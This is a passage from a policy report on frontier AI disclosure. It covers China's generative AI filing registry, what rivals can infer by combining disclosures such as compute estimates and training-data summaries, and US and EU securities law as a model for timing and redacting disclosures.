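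Officials approved seven other models that day, but companies in China had already launched almost 80 models with more than a billion parameters, according to Yicai's *Baidu, SenseTime, ByteDance Among First Eight to Open Public Access to LLMs*. Companies could evidently announce a model and show it to some people long before officials allowed them to open it to the whole public, and Baidu's rivals learned about Ernie Bot from Baidu itself.

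The CAC now publishes its national list about every two months. Its notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions by the end of October. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the number of filed services at the end of 2025 as 748, so companies completed more filings in the first ten months of 2026 (497) than in all of 2025 (446).

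The table uses that notice and three earlier ones. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* covers the March notice. The others appeared in 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| Filings completed in 2026 | New services | Total | Announced | Longest wait for publication |
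|---|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 48 | 796 | 17 March | 75 days |
| May and June | 120 | 988 | 10 July | 70 days |
| July and August | 124 | 1,112 | 14 September | 75 days |
| September and October | 133 | 1,245 | 20 November | 80 days |

A service that completed its filing on 1 September could therefore have waited 80 days to appear on the national list, while one that finished on 31 October waited 20 days. Some services appear sooner in other notices. The city of Beijing publishes its own between the national ones, and had 279 filed services by 19 August, according to 北京日报's *北京：新增20款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The CAC also issues occasional special notices. On 15 July it announced seven services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence, as Beijing's cyberspace office reported in *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026).

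### A trigger based on the audience

Both Chinese procedures start from who will use a model, whereas the American and European rules start from how much computation was used to train it. In China, a developer may have to file for a small tool that draws pictures for online shops, but not for a far more capable model that could plan a cyberattack, as long as only the developer's own staff use that model.

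The regulators' April 2023 draft was broader, covering both the development and the use of generative AI products to serve the public. The final version, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. Han Kun's lawyers wrote in *平衡与发展* (2023) that the exemption greatly reduced the compliance burden during development and reassured companies that wanted to use AI for their own work.

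Suppose a Chinese developer finishes training a model in March and keeps it internal until September, when it applies to file a public chatbot built on the model. It completes the filing on 1 November and launches the chatbot in December. The provincial office would first see the model in September, six months after training ended. If the CAC kept to its recent schedule, the service would appear on the national list in January, when rivals could already be using it. A local list might give rivals a few weeks' notice before the launch.

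### What a rival can learn

A rival usually learns nothing about a developer's best unreleased model, because the developer has no reason to file it. If the developer files, rivals see an entry only after officials have approved the service, and the entry contains no test score, compute figure or training date. A rival can tell that the developer had a model ready enough to submit, but not whether it is the developer's best model or a small one for phones.

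Upgrades are also hard to see in the registry. Only one of the more than 1,100 listed services changed its published details in September and October 2026. Developers update their models much more often than that, so a company can probably improve a filed service a great deal without any visible change to its entry.

Rivals also learn little from counting a company's entries, because the number mostly reflects how many apps and subsidiaries the company has. In Trivium China's data from April 2025, Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries, including a logistics model and a tool that generates dance videos, while DeepSeek, the developer of R1, had three.

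Trivium China suggests a better filter, which is to keep only the entries that show a company offers its technology to other developers. Serious AI companies are more likely to do this than companies that build an app on somebody else's model. The filter reduced 3,739 generative tools to 1,104, from roughly 650 companies. It is a reasonable way to find companies worth watching, but a rival would still need other evidence to tell which of them was close to the frontier. Trivium China thought it "highly possible" that another DeepSeek was among the entries, but couldn't tell which one it was.

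The registry also covers few foreign companies, which had only 0.5% of the tools, or about 19. An American developer that doesn't serve the Chinese public doesn't appear in it, but Chinese competitors can read the reports that developer publishes in California. American competitors get no comparable report from a Chinese developer unless that developer also falls under American or European rules. The race models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that every competitor has the same kind of information, so they don't show how this imbalance would affect safety.

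Domestic competitors might also learn from leaks of the confidential files, which contain much more than the public entries. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires officials who assess services to keep trade secrets confidential. But by Trivium China's count, state-affiliated organisations owned about 22% of the registered generative tools, so the state is both a reviewer and a competitor. A private developer could reasonably worry about a leak, though the ownership figures aren't evidence that one has happened.

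### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent changes concern what services show to the public. A mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. Rules for AI that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users followed on 15 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. The CAC's latest notice already includes one such service among the new filings.

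A national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that a national standards committee issued in February 2024 to guide companies' security assessments. Under that document, companies needed at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of 1,000 questions had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse.

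These exact thresholds concern forbidden or harmful content. The 2024 document also told providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for these dangers, so a company could meet every numerical requirement without measuring them.

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added its first article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring and assessment. It gives officials a basis for future rules on dangerous capabilities, but doesn't itself require developers to report them. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards bodies published in September 2025, discusses loss of human control in more detail, but it is guidance and doesn't require reporting either.

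In July 2026, China's main planning agency called for faster work on a general AI law, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin by the law firm Merits & Tree. Such a law could extend reporting to internal models or leave the present trigger unchanged.

Regulators increasingly enforce the rules through app stores and product pages. Services already online must show which filed or registered model they use and its number, so customers can see whose technology an app uses. In November 2026, Apple added a page where developers can declare that their generative AI apps comply with the rules in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). In July 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store had already removed almost 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services without the necessary permits, according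 to Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023).

### Content control or technical knowledge?

There are strong grounds for seeing the system as censorship. Article 4 of the Interim Measures tells providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites people to subvert state power or damages the country's image. Whether a service must file depends on its potential to influence public opinion, and companies have to submit the keywords they block. Enforcement also focuses on content. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, officials took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree.

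But content control doesn't explain everything in the registry. The first list included Meituan's algorithm for assigning deliveries, and Article 4 also covers discrimination, intellectual property and unfair competition. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, by the law firm Zhong Lun, describes algorithm filing as a transparency tool whose main purpose is to protect users.

In 2022, Interconnected's *So which algorithms do the Chinese regulators have* called the first list a sign that a major regulator had, for the first time, gained access to the algorithms behind the products it oversees. This probably overstates what officials receive. The documents listed in Guangzhou's guide include descriptions and a self-assessment, but not source code or model weights. An official could learn what kind of data a recommendation system uses and still be unable to predict what it will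 recommend.

In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022), Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, compared the public entries with the CAC's instructions to companies. They found that officials ask for much more than they publish, including details of training data. Sheehan argued in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that controlling information is a central goal of the rules, but that writing and enforcing them also gives officials expertise and tools, such as the registry, that they can reuse for other purposes.

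The generative AI procedure supports Sheehan's argument better than the algorithm registry does, because it lets officials test the model themselves. An unfiltered account set up to check political answers would also let a skilled tester see how well the model writes malicious code. It isn't publicly known whether provincial offices run such tests or have the staff to do so. Even if they do, they can test only models that a company plans to offer to the public, which may be much less capable than the ones its researchers use.

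## What rivals can infer by combining disclosures

Rivals can combine a Californian transparency report with an EU training summary, a building permit and a satellite photograph to work out something sensitive that none of these reveals alone. This is called the mosaic effect, and American lawyers have argued about it for decades, mostly in disputes over government secrets.

### The argument in secrecy cases

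A US agency can object to a Freedom of Information Act request on the grounds that the record looks harmless but would help an adversary who already has related information. The government often used this "mosaic theory" in the Reagan years, according to WNYC Studios, and Just Security reports that it has used it increasingly since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

*The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Pozen, 2005) was the first detailed study of mosaic claims. Pozen considered the theory essentially valid, but found that agencies had applied it in ways nobody could falsify. If an agency doesn't have to name the adversary or the missing pieces, a judge can't show that they don't exist. Pozen therefore argued, against precedent, that judges should examine mosaic claims more closely.

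In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) accepts that the theory describes something real but points out that people usually offer it as an argument. Davis, a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition, complained to Defense Media Network that the theory is ambiguous enough to justify withholding anything the government considers dangerous.

An AI developer could object to almost any disclosure rule by arguing that a rival might combine the disclosure with other information. It could say this even of a rule that it publish its training compute to the nearest power of ten. A regulator can test the objection by asking what the other information is and calculating what a rival could infer from the two together.

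### From a threshold notice to a start date

Suppose a rival knows that a developer has a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. The cluster's theoretical maximum is 10^20 operations per second, the level above which the 2024 US proposal would have required a report on it. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, partly because chips have to wait for data. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so a training run using the whole cluster would reach 10^25 operations in 2.9 days and 10^26 in 29 days.

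The rival then sees a notice, dated 15 June, that a new model has crossed 10^25. If the developer sent the notice within two weeks of the crossing, training began between 29 May and 12 June.

If the developer releases the model on 15 December, the rival can also calculate the most compute that training could have used. The cluster performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day, so even if training ran from 29 May until the release, the total would be no more than 6.9 × 10^26. Starting at the end of the two-week window would lower this only to 6.4 × 10^26. The rival already knew from the notice that the model was above 10^25, so it now has both a lower and an upper limit.

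These results depend on facts that the rival may not have:

| Assumption | Days to reach 10^25 | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster, 40% utilisation | 2.9 | 29 |
| 30% utilisation | 3.9 | 39 |
| 50% utilisation | 2.3 | 23 |
| Lower-precision arithmetic that doubles each chip's speed | 1.4 | 14 |
| Four equal training runs in parallel | 12 | 116 |
| One run on a tenth of the cluster | 29 | 289 |

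At the EU's threshold, not knowing the utilisation adds less than two days of uncertainty, much less than the two-week notice window adds. At 10^26, it adds about as much as the window does. The rival's main difficulty is not knowing how much of the cluster the run used. If four equal runs shared the cluster, training could have begun 26 days before the notice instead of 17, and if the run used only a tenth of the cluster, it could have begun 43 days before.

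OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments, not final training runs. A rival that assumed all of a developer's chips were training one model would badly overestimate the compute used to train it.

The EU's rules make the start date even harder to infer. A company that expects to cross the threshold might send its notice before training begins, in which case the notice date is only the earliest that training could have started. Rivals also see only the public list, where the entry may appear much later than the notice. Officials can therefore estimate the start date much better than rivals can, and publishing notice dates would reduce that advantage.

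### Estimating compute from outside

Outsiders can often estimate the size of a cluster even if no AI law requires its disclosure. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of data centres relies mainly on satellite images, permits and company statements. Its researchers look for cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They then count and measure the fans on the cooling units to estimate how much heat the units can remove, which shows roughly how much power the computers inside use. Air-quality permits for the diesel generators provide a second estimate.

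The researchers also need to know the chip type to convert power into computing capacity. 100 megawatts would run about 69,000 Nvidia H100 chips or 48,000 newer GB200s, based on the power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the GB200s would do about 1.8 times as much computing in total. If nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying at the time.

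Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power, in megawatts, to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In the worked example, an error of up to that size means the time to reach 10^26 operations could be from 21 to 40 days.

A few estimates have later been checked. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The Omaha match is encouraging, but it confirms only the cooling capacity, not the number of chips. Epoch AI also tuned its model on the sites where it had reference figures, so the model may be less accurate on new ones.

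It is harder to find out who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page estimates that the site holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, but lists Google DeepMind only as a speculative user. Cloud companies often keep their arrangements with AI developers secret. The database also covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, and small sites are the easiest to miss.

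For each developer's total, Epoch AI combines power figures, reported spending and leaks:

| Developer | Compute in use, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
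| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is among the most reliable because the company disclosed its own power capacity. A separate estimate from its reported cloud spending is close, at 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, though, the spending method gives a figure about a third higher than the power method. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind still overlap so much that a rival couldn't be sure which had more compute.

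AI companies also make such estimates of each other. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic depends largely on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI had a reason to make the comparison flattering to itself, but Anthropic reportedly paid only 42% as much as OpenAI for cloud computing in 2025, which suggests a wider gap. Suppliers can also reveal figures. Hill's *SpaceX IPO filing puts Anthropic’s Colossus bill at $15 billion a year* reports that SpaceX's prospectus disclosed that Anthropic was paying it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity.

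A developer doesn't need its own analysts for this work. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that SemiAnalysis sells private companies a data-centre model that also uses satellite images.

Estimates of the compute used in a single training run are much less certain. Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide gives two main methods for models whose developers don't publish this figure. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the utilisation, typically 30% to 50% for large runs. The other multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. When the developer has published most of the inputs, Epoch AI is 90% confident that its estimate is within a factor of three. That factor rises to 10 when the evidence is weaker and to 31 when the estimate is speculative.

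Epoch AI classes its estimate of GPT-4's training compute, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as speculative. With an uncertainty of a factor of 31 either way, the range runs from below the EU's threshold to well above California's. When an estimate is this uncertain, outsiders could learn a lot from a regulator's yes or no on whether the model exceeds a threshold, but would learn much less from an official figure for the data centre.

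### What the documents on GPT-6 Astra reveal

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. EU law required a summary of its training data, and OpenAI also published a system card, the kind of document that can include what California requires, and a launch post. China's registry adds nothing, because it lists services for the Chinese public. A rival who reads the three documents together can answer some questions much better than others:

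| Question about Astra | What a rival can infer | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a new model? | Yes, not a modified version of an earlier one | How much of its design OpenAI reused |
| When did OpenAI train it? | Training used web pages collected up to about May 2026 and probably continued into August | The start and end dates |
| How much text did it learn from? | More than 10 trillion tokens | The total and the mix of sources |
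| How much compute did it take? | A minimum, if the rival can guess the model's size | The actual figure |
| Did staff use it before release? | Yes, including as a coding agent | How long they used it and how much it sped up their work |
| How capable is it? | Its scores on dozens of tests | How far it exceeds the tests it has nearly maxed out |

The most revealing detail is the latest date for collecting training data in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which is 6 August, four weeks before release. If training used data from that day, OpenAI can't have had the finished version for more than 28 days before release. Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro gives a much looser limit, with ten months between data cut-off and release. The 28-day limit is not quite certain, because OpenAI writes only that it collected some of the data "no later than" 6 August.

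Internal use may have been long even if the gap for the finished version was short. OpenAI announced in August that Astra might have reached its critical threshold for cyberattack ability, so it must have been testing some version of the model at about the time it was still collecting data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted internal access before more staff could use Astra models as coding agents, but gives no dates for that use. A rival can therefore estimate the age of the product but not how long OpenAI had benefited from earlier versions from the same training run.

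OpenAI had earlier published separate summaries for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Each covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so a new summary suggests that OpenAI regarded the model as the start of a new lifecycle. Together, the three summaries suggest at least three such starts in under nine months, so a rival can learn more about OpenAI's pace from all three than from any one.

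The size bands are much less useful, even in combination. OpenAI ticked the largest text band for all three models, so a rival can't tell whether the amount of data grew. A business customer might also learn the model's parameter band from the EU's documentation form. If that band were 100 to 500 billion, then at six operations per parameter per token, 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would give a minimum of 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold. There is no maximum, because the text band has no upper limit. The minimum could also be too high if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many do.

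Providers also keep secret the list of websites they crawl, which could show rivals where to find good data. Astra's summary mentions types of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources. The AI Accountability Lab's review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, found that no provider had named the sites it crawled.

### Why capability is harder to reconstruct

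A data centre needs land, cooling and a power supply, all of which leave evidence that is hard to hide. A better training method is easier to conceal because it may exist only in code and be known to only a few researchers. The system card's section on training explains in general terms that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason, which rivals already knew. It gives no model size, compute figure or training dates.

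Rivals also struggle to work out how a released model was built. Epoch AI couldn't estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from its test scores, because reasoning models also use extra compute when they answer. A high score could also come from a better method. Anthropic's disclosure about its Claude models in December showed that outsiders can overestimate the size of a training run when much of the progress comes from better methods.

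Even capability can't be summarized in one figure. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra at 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 88%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, Fable 5.1 led with 65% to Astra's 57%. A rival could conclude from these results that the two companies were close, but would struggle to estimate how many months ahead either was.

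Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. As with an open-ended top band, a much stronger model would get the same result. OpenAI revealed more by publishing results on a new version of the test, built from flaws found between June and August. Astra scored 39% on it, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. Competitors can learn more about OpenAI's progress in cyberattacks from this voluntary comparison than from the mandatory training summary.

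All these scores came out with the product. Before then, rivals who combine disclosures mainly learn how much hardware a developer has, which limits what it can train but doesn't show what it has achieved. In the static race models, the danger comes from rivals knowing the capability gap accurately. Hardware is a poor guide to that gap, particularly when companies have similar amounts. They could still be misled into racing if each took the other's new data centre as proof of a breakthrough.

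### Limiting what rivals can combine

If all regimes used the same reporting fields and rounding, rivals would learn less by comparing disclosures made under different laws, because one would not reveal details that another had blurred. Even within a single form, one figure can reveal what another blurs, as with the compute and energy figures in the documentation that the EU gives national authorities. But common forms would also make it easier for rivals to compare developers, and lawmakers might settle on the most demanding form instead of the one that reveals the least.

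Regulators could also publish on common dates. If the Commission updated its list quarterly, like the confidential notices in the Federal Register proposal, the possible start dates in the worked example would span about 15 weeks instead of two. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a delay that long could prevent companies from maintaining a shared slowdown. Quarterly publication would also be a bad rule for incident reports, which other developers may need immediately.

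A joint review would address the mosaic effect most directly. Before publishing a report, an agency would check what a rival could infer by combining it with everything already public. The US proposal would have made this easier by sending notices about both clusters and training runs to one department. Today, regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany would have to share confidential files for such a review, creating new chances for a leak. They would also have no control over satellite images or an investor memo.

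Reviewers would face the problem Pozen described, because a cautious official can always imagine one more piece of information that rivals could combine with a disclosure. A sensible rule would require a developer that objects to disclosure to identify the other pieces, show the calculation and state how accurate the result would be. The start-date example could pass this test if the Commission planned to publish dated notices, but an objection to the present text bands would almost certainly fail.

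It is often best to accept that rivals will learn about a developer's hardware from its disclosures. Rivals can already buy estimates of each other's data centres or make their own, so official secrecy mostly keeps the figures from people with less money, such as academics and local residents. The case for secrecy is much stronger for test results on unreleased models and for training methods, because rivals have no comparable way to learn about them.

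## Securities law as a template

American securities law has dealt with a similar conflict since the 1930s. Investors need to know how a listed company is doing, but whatever it tells them also reaches its competitors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore requires companies to disclose certain facts at certain times and lets them withhold much of the rest. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so these rules now apply directly to a frontier developer.

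### What counts as material

Most of a company's disclosure duties cover only "material" facts. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what shareholders were told before voting on a takeover, the Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Disclosing it must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The court rejected a looser test, based on whether a shareholder *might* find the fact important, because it would lead companies afraid of lawsuits to bury shareholders in trivia.

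*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test to events that may never happen. Basic Inc. denied three times that it was discussing a merger, then agreed to one. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size.

Suppose a listed AI company would be worth $100 billion without a certain breakthrough and $200 billion with it, and its managers privately put the chance of success at 20%. The prospect adds 0.2 × $100 billion, or $20 billion, to the company's expected value. If the managers disclose their estimate and investors believe it, the effect on the share price depends on what investors had already assumed.

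| Chance investors had assumed | Company's value before the news | Value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 billion | $120 billion | +20% |
| 15% | $115 billion | $120 billion | +4% |
| 20% | $120 billion | $120 billion | None |
| 40% | $140 billion | $120 billion | −14% |

The news would almost certainly be material if investors knew nothing of the project, but a court might find the question harder if they had already guessed 15%. The Supreme Court has not set a percentage threshold for materiality. Accountants often treat errors below 5% as unimportant, but the SEC's staff warned in 1999 against relying on that rule alone.

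Materiality also depends on the size of the company. An expected gain of $20 billion is only 0.5% of the value of a $4 trillion conglomerate, so the same breakthrough could be material at an independent developer but immaterial at a laboratory inside a much larger company.

### Keeping a material fact secret

Companies can often keep even a material fact secret. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), the case from which the Supreme Court took its probability test, a mining company drilled into a huge body of ore in Ontario in November 1963. The company kept the result secret until the following April while it bought the surrounding land. The appeals court accepted the land purchases as a legitimate business reason for silence, but held that insiders who bought shares in the meantime broke the law.

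In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that investors can't sue over pure silence under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule. Macquarie Infrastructure stored fuel oil, including a high-sulphur type that faced new international shipping limits from 2020. The company didn't discuss the limits. Demand for its tanks fell, and its shares lost about 41% of their value. Moab, an investment fund, argued that SEC rules on known trends had required the company to disclose the issue. The court held that even if a company breaks such a rule, investors claiming fraud must show a half-truth, meaning a statement that the omission made misleading. The SEC can still enforce its own rules.

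The law is stricter about a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Buyers can sue if it omits a material fact that the rules require, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

If the company in the opening example were publicly traded, it could probably use its new model in secret from March to December, as long as it didn't deny having one and no scheduled report required it to discuss the model's effect on the business. Its executives couldn't trade on the secret. Selling new shares during that time would also be legally risky, so a developer that constantly needs to raise money has more reason to disclose progress than one that can pay for its own chips.

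### Scheduled reports and sudden events

Listed American companies report on a schedule and after certain events. Depending on the type of company, a quarterly report is due within 40 or 45 days after each of the first three quarters ends, and an annual report within 60 to 90 days after the year ends. Companies also file a "current report" on Form 8-K, normally within four business days of an event on the SEC's list, such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or the departure of a senior executive.

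The list doesn't include finishing a training run or finding a dangerous ability. A company can choose to report these under a heading for other events.

A company may not have to report even a very large computing deal on the form, which covers major contracts only if they fall outside the company's ordinary business. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings about their relationship. In June, SpaceX told SEC staff that it didn't have to file its contracts to supply Anthropic with computing capacity, arguing that they were ordinary business and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. At that point, Anthropic was due to pay about $44 billion to $46 billion by May 2029.

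The two companies then enlarged the arrangement, and Anthropic disclosed in October that it could spend up to $120.5 billion. None of the ten current reports SpaceX had filed since its June prospectus named Anthropic. Its quarterly reports mentioned only a "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic in late October. Competitors therefore learned about the larger deal because the buyer happened to be going public.

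Since December 2023, Form 8-K has had a separate item for cyber incidents. A company must report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay. If the attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, the company can wait up to 30 days, then up to another 30, and in extraordinary national-security cases up to 60 more.

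AT&T used this exception in 2024. It learned on 19 April that hackers had stolen records of its customers' calls and texts, obtained two delays from the Justice Department, and disclosed the theft 12 weeks after learning of it. An AI law could let developers delay disclosing dangerous capabilities on the same terms, with an outside official approving the delay and a limit on how long it lasts. California's SB 53 lets developers redact their reports without such approval.

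On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace quarterly reports with a single half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S, as Fenwick's *SEC Proposal Would Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S* explains. The annual report alone would cover the second half of the year. Form 8-K and the anti-fraud rules would stay, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*. SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued that the current rules are too rigid and that companies and their investors should choose how often to report, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*.

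Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* that professional bodies, including the CFA Institute, objected that the SEC's proposal to allow half-yearly reports would widen gaps in what investors know. Keep It Quarterly, a campaign group, counts more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them opposed, and says the SEC still intended to go ahead in August (*200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'*, 2026). The rule was still a proposal in September, when Persson (2026) warned in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back* that giving companies more options could make reporting less standardised. The SEC required half-yearly reports from 1955 until it moved to quarterly ones in 1970.

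The proposed change could add three months to a frontier developer's disclosure lag. Anthropic identified itself as a "non-accelerated filer" on its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so its interim reports would be due 45 days after each reporting period ends. If such a company signed an ordinary computing contract on 2 January, the first interim report covering that date would be due by 15 May under the present rules and by 14 August under the proposed ones.

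### Redacted contracts and private briefings

Companies must file their most important contracts, but they can black out terms that are not material and that they keep private. Since 2019 they have no longer had to ask the SEC first, though SEC staff can demand the full text afterwards. The materiality test suits competitive secrets well because a term can be trivial to investors but valuable to a rival.

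Anthropic's supplier contracts contain many such terms. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the company had blacked out the price of each group of chips, the revenue targets attached to Google's funding and the capacity units attached to Amazon's.

Rivals could still estimate some of Anthropic's capacity from other companies' filings, another example of the mosaic effect. The $1.25 billion a month in SpaceX's June prospectus was for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly $3,850 per chip a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At that price, the $3.1 billion a month in Anthropic's October filing would pay for about 806,000 chips. The true number could be much lower if the added chips are newer and cost more.

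The SEC also bans selective disclosure. Under Regulation FD, in force since 2000, a listed company that deliberately tells favoured investors or analysts something material must tell the public at the same time. If the disclosure is accidental, the company must publish the information promptly, usually within 24 hours. The rule exempts disclosures to people who agree to keep the information confidential.

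A listed developer that wants to impress its large shareholders with an unreleased model must therefore bind them to secrecy or disclose the information publicly, where its rivals can see it too. The rule doesn't stop the developer from showing the same model to a regulator or an embedded evaluator.

### Prompt disclosure in Europe

The EU starts from the opposite presumption. Under its Market Abuse Regulation, a company whose shares trade on an EU market must publish as soon as possible any inside information that directly concerns it. Inside information is precise, not yet public and likely to move the share price significantly. A company can delay if prompt publication would probably harm its legitimate interests, if the withheld information doesn't contradict its latest public statements on the subject, and if it can keep the information confidential. It must later tell the regulator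 that it delayed.

EU law also treats unlikely events differently. In a 2012 case about the early departure of Daimler's chief executive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a future event counts only if there is a realistic prospect of it, however large its effect would be. A 20% chance of a breakthrough that would double a company's value might fail this test, although it would probably be material in America.

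Under the same ruling, an intermediate step towards an event could itself be inside information, so companies sometimes had to publish news of a process that was still under way. An amending law, the Listing Act, ended that duty on 5 June 2026. A company in a protracted process has to publish only the final event. It must keep the steps confidential until then, and nobody may trade on them.

If applied to AI, the new rule would let developers delay disclosure for a long time. A developer could argue that a finished training run, the first safety tests and months of internal use were all steps towards a product launch. It would then publish at launch, as California's developers do.

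### What disclosure costs companies

Companies give up money to keep secrets, which suggests that they expect rivals to use what they learn. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, Floros and Johnson, 2016) found that nearly 40% of companies going public in America redacted something from their filings, and that these companies sold their shares at a larger discount to the first-day closing price than other companies did. *Redacted Disclosure* (Verrecchia and Weber, 2006) found that shares in companies that redacted contracts were also harder to trade. Neither study shows how much harm disclosure would have done, and some managers may have redacted information to hide bad news from investors rather than to protect secrets.

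Studies of reporting frequency disagree. *Financial Reporting Frequency and Corporate Innovation* (Fu, Kraft and colleagues, 2020) examined the period from 1951 to 1970, when American companies moved at different times from annual to half-yearly and quarterly reports. It compared companies that changed with similar ones that hadn't, and found that more frequent reporting reduced innovation, as measured by patents.

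Britain provides a more recent test, having required quarterly statements from 2007 to 2014. Robert Pozen, Suresh Nallareddy and Shivaram Rajgopal (2017) found in *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* that neither introducing nor ending the requirement had a material effect on investment. By the end of 2015, fewer than 10% of companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports. British quarterly statements could be brief and mostly descriptive, which may explain the difference.

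Even the American result provides little evidence about competitors. Fu and colleagues attribute it to managers neglecting long-term research because they worry about the next quarter's profit, which could happen even if no rival read the reports.

A German reform offers better evidence on competition. Many private companies ignored a duty to publish their accounts until the government began enforcing it around 2007. Compliance then rose from under 10% to over 90%. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke studied this reform and the size thresholds in European reporting rules in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (2019). They found that forced publication discouraged companies from innovating. Competitors, suppliers and customers gained from the information, but not enough to offset the loss, and innovation became concentrated in a few large firms.

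This seems to conflict with the American patent reform, after which earlier publication coincided with more research spending. The most likely explanation is that inventors can still obtain a patent after their application becomes public, whereas a company can't stop others from entering a profitable niche that its accounts reveal. AI developers rely mostly on trade secrets, so the German companies are probably the closer comparison. But accounts are very different from safety reports, and a regulator who wants to slow frontier development might not object to less innovation.

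### Anthropic's offering documents

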